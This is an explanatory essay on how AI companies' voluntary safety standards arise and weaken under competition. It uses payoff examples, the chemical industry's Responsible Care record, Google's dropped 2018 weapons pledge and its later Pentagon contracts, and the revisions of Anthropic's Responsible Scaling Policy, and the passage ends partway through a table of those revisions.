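# How AI companies' voluntary safety standards arise and change under competition

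## What a company's own safety standard is and why competitors affect it

A voluntary safety standard is a safety rule that a company sets for itself without being legally required to. The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, have all written such rules. Because a company writes its own rules, it can also change or drop them. How long a rule lasts therefore depends heavily on how much the company loses by keeping it while competitors do something else.

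Some of these rules concern training and release. For instance, a developer might promise not to release any model that can help someone make a biological weapon until it has built filters against that use. Companies now tend to put such promises in a frontier safety framework, a published document that sets out how a company will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covers twelve companies with such frameworks in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The main drawback for a company is that keeping the promise may delay a release.

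A usage restriction is a rule on what customers may do with a model, such as a ban on using it to choose targets for weapons. The restriction costs the company contracts, which a rival without it can pick up.

Companies also promise to disclose what they do, which leaves them free to act as they like as long as they report it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) examines eight pledges, one of which was to report publicly on capabilities and safety. Anthropic (2026), announcing the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, promised to report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Such promises are easy to keep, though a company that reports its own weaknesses can look worse than a rival that reports nothing.

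### Thresholds, safeguards and marginal risk

Most frontier safety frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are described levels of model ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. For example, a model crosses OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, which METR quotes, if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Safeguards are measures that lower the risk, such as a filter that blocks questions about growing a pathogen, or tight security around the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Security matters because a thief who has the weights can run the model without the filter.

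An if-then commitment is a developer's promise that if a model reaches a specified capability threshold, the developer will have specified safeguards in place or stop. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives an example in which the threshold is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Once a model has that ability, the developer may offer it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and may store the weights only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. A developer that cannot do both should neither release the model nor keep it. Developers cannot directly test whether a model would help someone make and release such a weapon, so they rely on easier tests and can leave a buffer by acting before a model clearly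 has the ability.

People who disagree about when the danger will come can sign the same promise, which is part of its appeal. Those who think the danger is remote expect to pay for little more than testing. In a competitive market this is also a weakness, because a company signs when keeping the promise costs little and faces the larger costs when it has a very capable model ready to sell.

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what already exists, including the models others have released. Suppose a model can explain a difficult step in making a toxin. The marginal risk is close to zero if a rival's freely downloadable model explains the step equally well, and it is the full risk if nothing else explains it. The result therefore depends on the baseline, and companies have chosen different ones. OpenAI's biology threshold compares the model with the tools available in 2021, so later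 releases by rivals do not lower the measured risk. Meta's thresholds depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, which could allow rivals' releases to count. If the baseline includes rivals' latest releases, five companies could each release a model slightly more helpful to an attacker than the last, and together reach a level of risk that none of them would have accepted in one step.

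### Two companies and one safeguard

Competition can push safety spending up as well as down. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) begin with the ordinary incentives to make products safe. Customers will pay more for a safe product if they can tell it from an unsafe one, and accidents can damage a company's reputation and lead courts to make it pay. They argue that these incentives are weaker in AI. Buyers cannot inspect a neural network for safety, and much of the harm falls on people who didn't buy the product. A large enough disaster would also exceed anything the company could pay, so the company has reason to give that risk too little weight. If arriving first brings a lasting advantage, every month of testing also weakens the company's market position. They concede that this advantage may be weak or absent in AI, in which case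 companies have less reason to rush.

Askell and colleagues fear a race to the bottom, in which one company cuts its safety work to move faster, its rivals cut theirs to catch up, and all of them end up in roughly their old positions with riskier products. Drug companies also profit from speed, but Askell and colleagues think they mostly avoid this because regulation, liability and market forces make them bear more of the cost of failures. Anthropic uses "race to the top" for a situation in which companies have an incentive to improve their safeguards as rivals do.

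An example with invented numbers can produce either race. Two companies each earn 10, and safeguards cost each of them 2. A company that adopts safeguards alone also loses 4 in sales to its rival, perhaps because its product comes out later or refuses more requests. Each company without safeguards costs both companies 3, say through accidents that put customers off the whole industry.

If both companies adopt the standard, each ends up with 10 − 2 = 8. If neither does, each suffers from its own carelessness and the other's, and ends up with 10 − 3 − 3 = 4. If only one adopts it, that company ends up with 10 − 2 − 4 − 3 = 1 and its rival with 10 + 4 − 3 = 11.

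| Earnings of A, B | B adopts | B does not adopt |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts** | 8, 8 | 1, 11 |
| **A does not adopt** | 11, 1 | 4, 4 |

Company A does better without safeguards whether B has them (11 against 8) or not (4 against 1). The same is true for B. So even if neither company is reckless, both go without safeguards and get 4 each, when they could have had 8 each with them.

If customers favour the safer company, a company that adopts the standard alone takes 3 in sales from its rival. The adopter then earns 10 − 2 + 3 − 3 = 8, and the rival earns 10 − 3 − 3 = 4. Each company now earns 8 if it adopts and 4 if it doesn't, whatever the other does.

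Let *c* be the cost of safeguards, *s* the sales a company loses if it alone adopts them (negative if it gains sales), and *h* the harm that a company without safeguards causes to each of the two companies. Against a rival with safeguards, a company gets 10 − *c* if it adopts them and 10 + *s* − *h* if it doesn't. Against a rival without them, it gets 10 − *c* − *s* − *h* if it adopts them and 10 − 2*h* if it doesn't. In both cases, a company does better with safeguards if *h* > *c* + *s*, that is, if the harm avoided exceeds the cost plus the sales lost. In the first version, *h* is 3 and *c* + *s* is 2 + 4 = 6, so a company does better without safeguards. In the second, *h* is still 3 but *c* + *s* is 2 − 3 = −1, so it does better with them.

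The two companies would jointly gain from adopting whenever 2*h* > *c*. With a cost of 2 and lost sales of 4, any harm between 1 and 6 leaves them stuck in an outcome that both dislike. If adopting had no effect on sales, they would have adopted unprompted at a harm of 3, since that exceeds the cost of 2. *h* includes only the harm that comes back to the company making the choice, so the company's calculation leaves out harm to its rival or the public.

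Whether real customers make *s* positive or negative probably depends on the safeguard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, gets a more hopeful result from an economic model in which one company supplies an AI model and several competing firms build products on it. The firm that sells a product bears the cost of accidents, so spending on safety reduces that cost and helps the firm win business from rivals. Competition generally pushes these firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit. The supplier may still spend too little on safety, because its fees do not fully reward it for the benefit.

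Tsoy analyzes only lower-impact errors, such as toxic output or unqualified advice. This limit matters because customers notice when a chatbot gives bad legal advice, but hardly any can see that a supplier has made a one-in-a-thousand disaster less likely. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) likewise predicts that fierce competition will produce considerable safety investment for many types of accident, but argues that frontier AI companies neglect research on catastrophic ones.

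### When the best choice depends on the rival

In the example so far, a company's best choice is the same whatever its rival does, because each careless company is assumed to add its own separate harm. A catastrophe might work differently, because one careless company could be enough to ruin both. Suppose the cost of safeguards and the lost sales are the same as in the first version, but one company without safeguards costs each company 7 and a second adds nothing. If its rival has safeguards, a company earns 8 by adopting them and 10 + 4 − 7 = 7 by going without. If its rival has none, it earns 10 − 2 − 4 − 7 = −3 by adopting them and 3 by going without. Each company therefore earns more with safeguards only if the other has them.

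In the original example no amount of trust would have helped, but with these payoffs trust matters, as Askell and colleagues emphasise. A company should adopt the standard only if it is more than six-sevenths (about 86%) sure that its rival will too.

This is when a company has the most reason to prefer a competitor-contingent commitment, whose force depends on what competitors do, over a unilateral commitment, which it keeps regardless. The Carnegie Endowment primer suggests an "escape clause" that would let a developer stop adhering if someone who does not adhere is close to building more capable models. Such a clause protects a careful company from being the only one to follow the standard, but it also gives every company a reason to judge its rivals harshly.

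Economists have reached similar results with more elaborate models. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), when the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, companies prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two companies choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the leader's development gets ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. In the equilibria the paper focuses on, low risk leads to racing, intermediate risk allows either racing or restraint, and high risk rules out an unrestrained race. Restraint is harder to sustain if companies can hide new capabilities until release, because a company that secretly speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

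The two-company example leaves out much of this. It assumes that everyone knows *h*, but an overconfident developer may greatly underestimate it. The companies also compete only once, whereas real companies compete again with every new model and can respond to a rival's cut in safety by cutting their own. Askell and colleagues think that one-shot games therefore make cooperation look harder than it is. The example also omits law, although liability would raise *h* and regulation could require safeguards. It includes reputation only as a crude effect on sales. Real markets also have more than two companies. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, presents a model in which fragmentation shifts a fixed pool of industry resources toward speed.

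### What makes a commitment credible

A promise can change a company's decision if breaking it would harm the company. Credibility is the degree to which outsiders have reason to expect that a company will keep its commitment when keeping it is costly. In the first version of the example, adopting leaves a company 3 worse off than not adopting. If both companies have promised to adopt, each will keep its word only if it expects to lose more than 3 by breaking it, in customers, staff, fines or anything else it values. If outsiders would catch a breach only one time in four, the penalty has to exceed 12, which is more than the company's basic earnings of 10.

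Outsiders therefore have to be able to check whether a company is keeping its promises, which is hard with AI. The Carnegie Endowment primer points out that a model may fail a test of dangerous ability and then succeed with different prompts or additional tools. A reader who sees only the company's summary of its tests may be unable to tell whether it kept its promise. Someone also has to be able to act on a breach, whether a board, a customer with a contract, a court or a regulator. According to the primer, the long-run hope lies in qualified outside auditors and regulation, and voluntary promises alone are unlikely to stop companies "from racing toward large commercial opportunities".

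A company can also avoid breaking a rule by changing it first. A sensible company will do so if revising the rule would harm it less than breaking it. A commitment is therefore credible only if changing it is hard and visible, for instance because the board must approve the change and the company must publish the old and new wording side by side with its reasons. All twelve frameworks in METR's survey provide for updates, as they should while the science is young. But *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes that companies revise their commitments unilaterally, and that when one weakens its standards, the others face market incentives to follow.

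### Evidence from the chemical industry

AI companies' safety standards are only a few years old, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the evidence on their long-term effectiveness as limited. The American chemical industry's standards have a longer record. Its trade association created a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989 in response to declining public opinion. The share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, and an accident at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands, had damaged the reputation of every chemical company. Every member of the association had to adopt six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes called for continuing reductions in pollution but did not specify how large they should be. Companies graded their own progress, and after a decade the association had not expelled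 any member for falling short.

King and Lenox tested the programme's results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business. Dirtier companies were more likely to be members. In one statistical model, members improved more slowly than non-members. In another, which controlled for fixed differences between companies, membership had no significant effect. There was no sign in either model that the programme sped up improvement. The data explain only a small part of the variation in emissions, so the finding of slower improvement is the less certain of the two.

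King and Lenox suggest that membership could act as a "smoke screen", making careful and careless companies look alike. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company did less damage to others in the industry after the industry formed its self-regulatory body. Members may thus have had a better collective reputation without cutting their emissions any faster.

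For accidents, by contrast, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3%, using data on 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001. A second method gave only 0.66, so the size of the effect is quite uncertain, though both methods found a reduction. The contrast with emissions fits the two-company example, because an explosion damages the company's own plant, whereas much of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people.

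The programme made third-party certification mandatory in 2005, but Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no statistically significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents. An auditor can establish that a company follows a code, but that helps only if the code requires the right things and failing the audit has consequences for the company.

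American nuclear power had a stronger arrangement. The operators' own body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, inspects plants. King and Lenox report that it twice passed its assessments to the government regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. They consider the threat of being reported to the regulator a likely reason for the institute's better reputation, along with the small number of companies involved. Regulation also kept economic competition between operators weak, so an operator risked losing fewer sales by being careful.

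## Google's 2018 pledge against weapons work and its removal in 2025

In June 2018 Google made a unilateral commitment not to design or deploy AI for weapons, and in February 2025 it withdrew the commitment.

### The protest over Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. Google joined late that year. Its software labelled buildings and other objects in the footage, which helped Air Force analysts pick out targets. Few people at Google knew about the work until journalists revealed it in March 2018. According to The Intercept (2019), Google told employees that the contract was worth only $9 million, but leaks showed that executives expected it to grow to $250 million a year and lead to other defence work.

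In April thousands of employees signed a letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, which IT-Online (2018) printed. They wrote that Google "should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel Maven and to publish and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. The Intercept reported that several employees also resigned, while *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) put the number in the dozens.

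On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that Google would let the contract lapse in March 2019. Google gave it up because of pressure from employees rather than from customers or competitors. Greene said that the backlash had been bad for the company, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly won’t renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018). The Intercept (2018) reported the same day that Google had not ruled out other military AI contracts. Google published its AI Principles six days later.

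### What Google promised

The principles consisted of seven objectives, such as being "socially beneficial", and a list of applications that Google said it would not pursue:

- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm;
- weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose or implementation is to injure people or directly help to injure them;
- surveillance technologies that violate "internationally accepted norms";
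- anything built for a purpose that conflicts with generally recognised human rights or international law.

The pledge was narrower than the letter's demand. The item on overall harm allowed Google to proceed where the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The weapons item depended on a product's main purpose or implementation, which left room for argument about software like Maven's. Google had described that project as "non-offensive", and labelling objects in a video is a different task from firing at them. Google also said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

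For uses outside the list, Google said it would consider whether a technology was unique or more generally available. This was an early form of the marginal-risk argument, which returned in 2025. Google named no outside party to check its compliance, and it stated from the start a "willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time".

### What the pledge cost

Google gave up a small contract that might have become a large one. Microsoft and Amazon soon took up the work, according to Windows Central's *When Google abandoned a Pentagon project in 2018*, which drew on contracts found by the researcher Jack Poulson. Palantir, a data-analysis company, gained the most. Poulson's *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool* describes a Maven contract worth $91.2 million that began in September 2020. The ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract passed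 $1 billion in May 2025, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the think tank CSIS. Google would not necessarily have won all of that work, because Palantir built a platform for combining data and planning strikes, whereas Google had supplied image recognition.

The Pentagon's Project Maven kept using Google's algorithms after the contract ended, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's history of Maven. Another company maintained the algorithms until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work. Google's own ethics review had approved a new vendor for Maven, which was to run some of its workloads on Google's ordinary cloud service.

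In October 2018, Google dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, and that it lacked government certifications for parts of the contract. Firstpost noted that Amazon and Microsoft already had higher security clearance, so Google might well have lost even if it had stayed in. According to Android Central's *Google withdraws its bid for Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract*, Google also said it would have bid for portions of the work if the Pentagon had been willing to use several suppliers. Microsoft won the contract, Amazon sued, and the Pentagon eventually abandoned JEDI.

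Google continued to do business with militaries after the pledge. Under a contract called Project Nimbus, it supplied cloud and AI services to Israel, including its military. In May 2024 about 200 employees of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, signed a letter urging it to drop military contracts. They made up around 5% of the laboratory's staff, according to GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind*.

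### Three revisions in thirteen months

By then OpenAI had loosened its own rule. Until 10 January 2024, its usage policy explicitly banned "military and warfare" uses. The new policy still banned using OpenAI's models to harm people, for example by developing or using weapons, but no longer mentioned the military. Army Technology reported that an OpenAI spokesperson told journalists the company was working on cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and that the old wording had left it unclear whether such work was allowed. OpenAI also said it wanted a policy that was easier to read. However, a ban with an exception for cybersecurity would have been just as clear. According to The Decoder, the spokesperson would not say whether the ban on harming others generally excluded military use.

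Meta followed in November 2024. Anyone can download the weights of its Llama models, but its terms forbid military, warfare and espionage uses. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, announced that Meta would make Llama available to American national security agencies and their contractors. He argued that this would help the United States in "the global race for AI leadership". Meta made a similar exception for Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Days before the announcement, news had broken that researchers had used an older Llama model to develop tools for China's military. Meta could hardly enforce its ban against people who already had the weights, so the ban mainly held back American contractors who respected the licence.

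Google dropped its list on 4 February 2025, almost thirteen months after OpenAI's change and three months after Meta's. James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, replaced the 2018 principles with three tenets in *Responsible AI*, a post about Google's annual report on the subject. The tenets are "Bold Innovation", "Responsible Development and Deployment" and "Collaborative Progress, Together". The post also announced a longer Frontier Safety Framework, so Google added to its rules on severe risks from its models while removing its rules on weapons.

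| Subject | June 2018 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Google will not design or deploy AI for them | No specific rule |
| Surveillance | Google will not design or deploy AI for it if it violates international norms | No specific rule |
| International law and human rights | Google will not build technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles | Google's work will stay consistent with widely accepted principles |
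| Other harm | Benefits must substantially outweigh risks | Benefits must substantially outweigh risks |
| Military and security work | Continues in areas such as cybersecurity and training | Companies and governments should build AI that "supports national security" |

Manyika and Hassabis gave several reasons. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and that bodies such as the G7 had since published common principles that companies could rely on. They also wrote of "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", in which democracies ought to lead. They did not mention that the list was gone, so a reader had to compare the two versions to see what Google had withdrawn. Tiku and De Vynck (2025) reported in *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* that the list had still been in place on 30 January.

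Ten days later, Hassabis was more direct, saying in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025), "Our values and our intent has not changed." In his view, circumstances had changed, because many companies now offered capable models, including Chinese and open-source ones, and Western democratic values were under threat. He still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, but pointed out that some countries were building them.

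Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025) predicted "a race to the bottom" and argued that the reversal showed why voluntary guidelines cannot replace law. The group conceded that outsiders could not tell how closely Google had followed its old principles, but said staff had at least been able to cite them when objecting to a project. Amnesty International's *Google’s Shameful Decision to Reverse its Ban on AI for Weapons* (2025) called the change a "dangerous precedent". Google's shares fell at about the same time, but the BBC's *Concern over Google ending ban on AI weapons* attributed this to disappointing financial results.

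### The contracts that followed

In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gave all defence personnel access to Google's Gemini chatbot. In March 2026 Google supplied Gemini agents for unclassified work. International Business Times UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026) gives these dates and cites a Reuters report that Pentagon deals with major AI companies were worth up to $200 million each. The 2018 principles allowed a lot of military work, so Google could probably have defended an office chatbot under them.

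The contract Google signed on 27 April 2026 is much harder to reconcile with them. It lets the Pentagon use Google's models on classified networks for "any lawful governmental purpose". OpenAI and xAI had accepted the same terms earlier in the year, and Anthropic had refused them. The contract states that the models "should not be used for" mass surveillance within the United States, or for autonomous weapons that lack proper human oversight. But it gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, pointed out in Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* that "should not" places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Google also agreed to help adjust its safety filters at the government's request, whereas OpenAI said it kept full control of its own, according to The Decoder's *Google signs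 AI deal with the Pentagon*.

More than 600 employees had asked Pichai to refuse classified work. They argued that Google's representatives could not know how the military was using a model on a classified network. Google signed the deal the same day, and staff learned of it from the news. A spokesperson called it an extension of an existing agreement and said that Google still opposed mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reported that on 1 May the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements for its classified networks.

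Some employees left Google DeepMind over Google's military work. Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* describes months of campaigning inside the company. Biddle's *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026) reports that the engineer Sofia Liguori resigned in October over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher, also left, doubting that Google could monitor what the military did with its models. Google replied that it reviews public-sector contracts against its policies and principles, according to Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind employees resign over Pentagon AI deals, citing ethical concerns*.

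### Whether competition caused the revisions

OpenAI's rivals may have followed it in loosening their rules to avoid losing business, but the order of events fits just as well with all three companies responding to the same changes in the world. None of them said it was copying another. The competition that Clegg, Manyika and Hassabis wrote about was mainly between countries.

Companies were also competing for contracts long before the revisions. By 2020, Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir were taking defence work that Google had given up, yet Google kept its pledge for more than four years after that. If competition caused the revisions, something must have intensified its effect in 2024 and 2025.

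One possible explanation is the size of the market. A contract worth up to $200 million is small beside the $75 billion that Google's parent company planned to spend on AI in 2025. But the Pentagon's latest budget request, which Kraus cites, includes $58.5 billion for AI-enabled command and control and another $54 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems. Language models also changed what companies could sell. In 2018 Google supplied image recognition for a particular military task, but by 2025 it had a general-purpose product that an army could use for almost anything.

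The war in Ukraine probably contributed to that demand. From the spring of 2022 an American army corps used Maven to find Russian targets and pass their locations to Ukraine, as many as 267 in one day. Maven then spread through every branch of the American armed forces. The war may also have made defence work more respectable among engineers, which would fit Hassabis's remark about threatened democratic values. But the war alone can't explain when Google dropped its pledge, because the company kept it for almost three years after the invasion.

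Donald Trump's return to office matches the date of Google's change more closely. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that the change came weeks after Pichai attended the inauguration. Yet OpenAI and Meta had revised their rules while Joe Biden was president, so the new administration can't have started the trend. The annual report also gave Google an ordinary occasion to revise its principles. At most, the change of president seems to have affected when Google acted and how much criticism it expected from Washington.

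Staff had also lost much of their leverage. About 4,000 employees signed a protest that helped end Google's work on Maven in 2018. More than 600 signed against the classified contract in 2026, but they did not delay it. By then Google was openly seeking this work. At a DeepMind meeting in January 2026, an executive said the company was "leaning more" into national security, according to TechSpot. If protest was what made military contracts hard for Google to take on in 2018, the main reason for the pledge went away when protest weakened.

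Hassabis's point about widely available models is a marginal-risk argument. It has some merit, because a refusal by Google achieves less when the Pentagon can buy a similar model elsewhere. The argument is weaker for classified networks, where few models were available. When the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic in 2026, Emil Michael, the undersecretary responsible for research, said that switching to other companies' models was not easy. A supplier's refusal could still cause the Pentagon real trouble, at least until more suppliers signed.

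The evidence that commercial competition influenced Google is stronger for the 2026 contract than for the 2025 revision. OpenAI and xAI had already accepted "any lawful" use, so by refusing it Google would have been holding out for terms its rivals had given up. In a staff newsletter on the day of the signing, Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, defended the company's position by citing "the consensus that has emerged in the field regarding lawful use of AI".

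## Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI researchers and makes the Claude models, promised in September 2023 to stop training more capable models whenever its safeguards fell behind them. This differed from Google's weapons pledge, which listed products that the company would not build. Anthropic set out its promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the first frontier safety framework from an AI company. It first applied the policy's stricter safeguards to a model in May 2025, eight days after revising the policy for the third time.

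### How the first version worked

Version 1.0 drew on an idea that Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, the group now called METR, were developing. The policy covered only catastrophes, meaning harm that a model directly causes on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. A chess program is ASL-1. Claude 2, Anthropic's best model at the time, was ASL-2, because it showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but was too unreliable to be much use to an attacker. A model would be ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic left the definition of ASL-4 for later.

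Each level came with two sets of safeguards. Anthropic needed containment measures, mainly security for the weights, before it trained a model at that level, and deployment measures before anyone, including its own staff, used the model. At ASL-3, criminal gangs and other attackers without state backing should be unlikely to steal the weights. World-class experts should also test the model for dozens of hours on each dangerous topic and fail to get serious help from it.

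Anthropic promised to test a model each time its effective compute grew fourfold, and every three months to catch gains from better prompting and tools. Effective compute measures how much computing power a model would have taken to train with older techniques, so better algorithms raise it just as more chips do. Anthropic designed the tests to trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which it expected danger. If a model fell just below the trigger at one test, its effective compute could grow at most fourfold by the next, which would still leave it below the expected danger level by a factor of about 1.5 (6 ÷ 4).

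If a test went off, the policy laid down what Anthropic would do:

1. If the containment measures for the next level were ready, it would switch them on and continue training.
2. If they were not, it would pause training and examine whether the test had been too cautious.
3. If so, it would write new tests and amend the policy before resuming.
4. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its containment measures in place.
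5. If the model had already passed the next level, Anthropic would lock down the weights, and its executives would decide whether to delete them.

Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, during which customers would keep access to existing models. Its board had to approve any change to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to hold the company to account, and Anthropic had to publish the change before acting on it. These provisions made the promise easier to keep and harder to change unnoticed. However, Anthropic ran the tests itself and decided whether a test had been too cautious.

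### Why Anthropic made the promise

Anthropic explained its original purposes in February 2026, when it replaced the policy with a version that, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, turned some of its own commitments into recommendations for the whole industry. There were four:

- **To force its own hand.** If a model could not launch without safeguards, a fast-growing staff would treat the safeguards as urgent.
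- **To lead others to copy it.** Anthropic hoped that similar policies would become an industry standard or shape the law.
- **To build agreement about risk.** When a model reached a threshold, Anthropic would adopt the safeguards alone and use its test results to persuade other companies and governments to act.
- **To prepare for joint action.** Anthropic expected that later levels would require protections no single company could provide, such as stopping misuse by states. It hoped governments would be ready to help by then.

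Anthropic had already stated the second purpose in 2024, when it wrote that it wanted its approach to be "exportable", so that purpose, at least, was not added in hindsight. The last two purposes rest on the assumption that acting alone would eventually stop being enough. Anthropic had therefore promised to pause alone at levels where it doubted it could meet the conditions for resuming alone.

### Exceptions for reckless rivals

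Version 1.0 was close to a unilateral commitment, with one exception. Anthropic could imagine "a substantial loosening of these restrictions" in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. An ordinary competitor with weak safeguards would not have qualified. AI would also have to be useful in stopping the threat, and Anthropic would loosen the restrictions only in consultation with governments and explain the decision publicly as far as possible.

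Anthropic addressed ordinary competitors in a footnote about marginal risk, where it said it would not count other companies' language models in the baseline when judging how much danger its own model added. It reasoned that the fact that other models pose a danger "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to." This ruled out the gradual weakening of standards that can occur when a company includes rivals' releases in its baseline.

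Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) contained a much broader exception. If another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". Anthropic argued that its own model would then add little to the risk. If it lowered the safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall danger, including the danger from its own models, and put significant effort into persuading the American government to regulate. The exception no longer required that the other developer resemble a rogue state or that Anthropic consult a government before loosening its rules.

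From October 2024, Anthropic's promise to pause depended partly on what its competitors did. A rival's release could justify weaker safeguards on a model that Anthropic agreed was dangerous, but it could not make that model count as harmless. Anthropic still judged danger by comparing its models with what people could find online in 2023.

Anthropic did not mention the new clause in its list of the "most notable changes" in version 2.0. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the previous policy as a commitment made "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That fairly describes version 1.0 but not version 2.2, which still contained the clause. Anthropic gave other reasons for each later change, so there is no sign that it ever used the exception.

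### What the revisions changed

After a year, Anthropic reviewed its compliance with the policy and reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. It also reported that some tests left out standard ways of getting the best performance from a model, and that it had replaced the sample tasks for testing autonomy without amending the policy, though the old wording arguably required an amendment. In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking. Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing the lapses, but it then relaxed two requirements it had not met, the testing deadline and the buffer.

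The changelog at the end of version 3.4 lists the main changes in all three revisions and Anthropic's reasons for them. The last column of this table is a judgement about the effect of the changes.

| Version | Old rule | New rule | Anthropic's reason | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A model that shows early signs of autonomous replication needs ASL-3 | The ability is a "checkpoint" that leads to more tests and faster preparation | This level of ability does not warrant ASL-3 | Looser |
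| 2.0 | Full tests at every fourfold rise in effective compute and every three months | The same, but every six months | Frequent deadlines got in the way of better tests | Looser |
| 2.0 | A sixfold buffer, and 1% of compute for drawing out a model's abilities | Match a realistic attacker's effort and make informal forecasts | The science cannot yet support precise numbers | Looser |
| 2.0 | Tests specified in advance show whether a model needs the next level | Anthropic must argue that the model is far enough from each threshold | Fixed tests can miss new risks or be too cautious | Mixed |
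| 2.0 | Detailed ASL-3 measures | Broad standards that the measures must meet | Safeguards can adapt as understanding improves | Looser |
| 2.0 | ASL-2 security covers distillation, which means copying a model by training on its outputs | Requirement removed | ASL-2 models are not dangerous enough | Looser |
| 2.0 | No firm threshold for automating AI research | New threshold | Such a model could speed up AI faster than anyone can assess the risks | Tighter |
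| 2.0 | Quarterly internal reports on implementation | Written reports on abilities and safeguards, with more outside input | Decision makers get a fuller picture | Tighter |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Define the next level's tests before training a model at the current one | Reconsider all thresholds whenever safeguards go up a level | Thresholds do not fall into neat levels | Looser |
| 2.1 | One weapons threshold, for help to novices | A second threshold, for help to state weapons programmes | Clarifies what requires more than ASL-3 | Tighter |
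| 2.1 | One AI research threshold, with at least ASL-3 security and probably more | ASL-3 security for automating a junior researcher's job, and at least ASL-4 for dramatically faster progress | The same | Mixed |
| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security leaves out only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state | It leaves out all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones | Theft by insiders adds little to the relevant risks | Looser |

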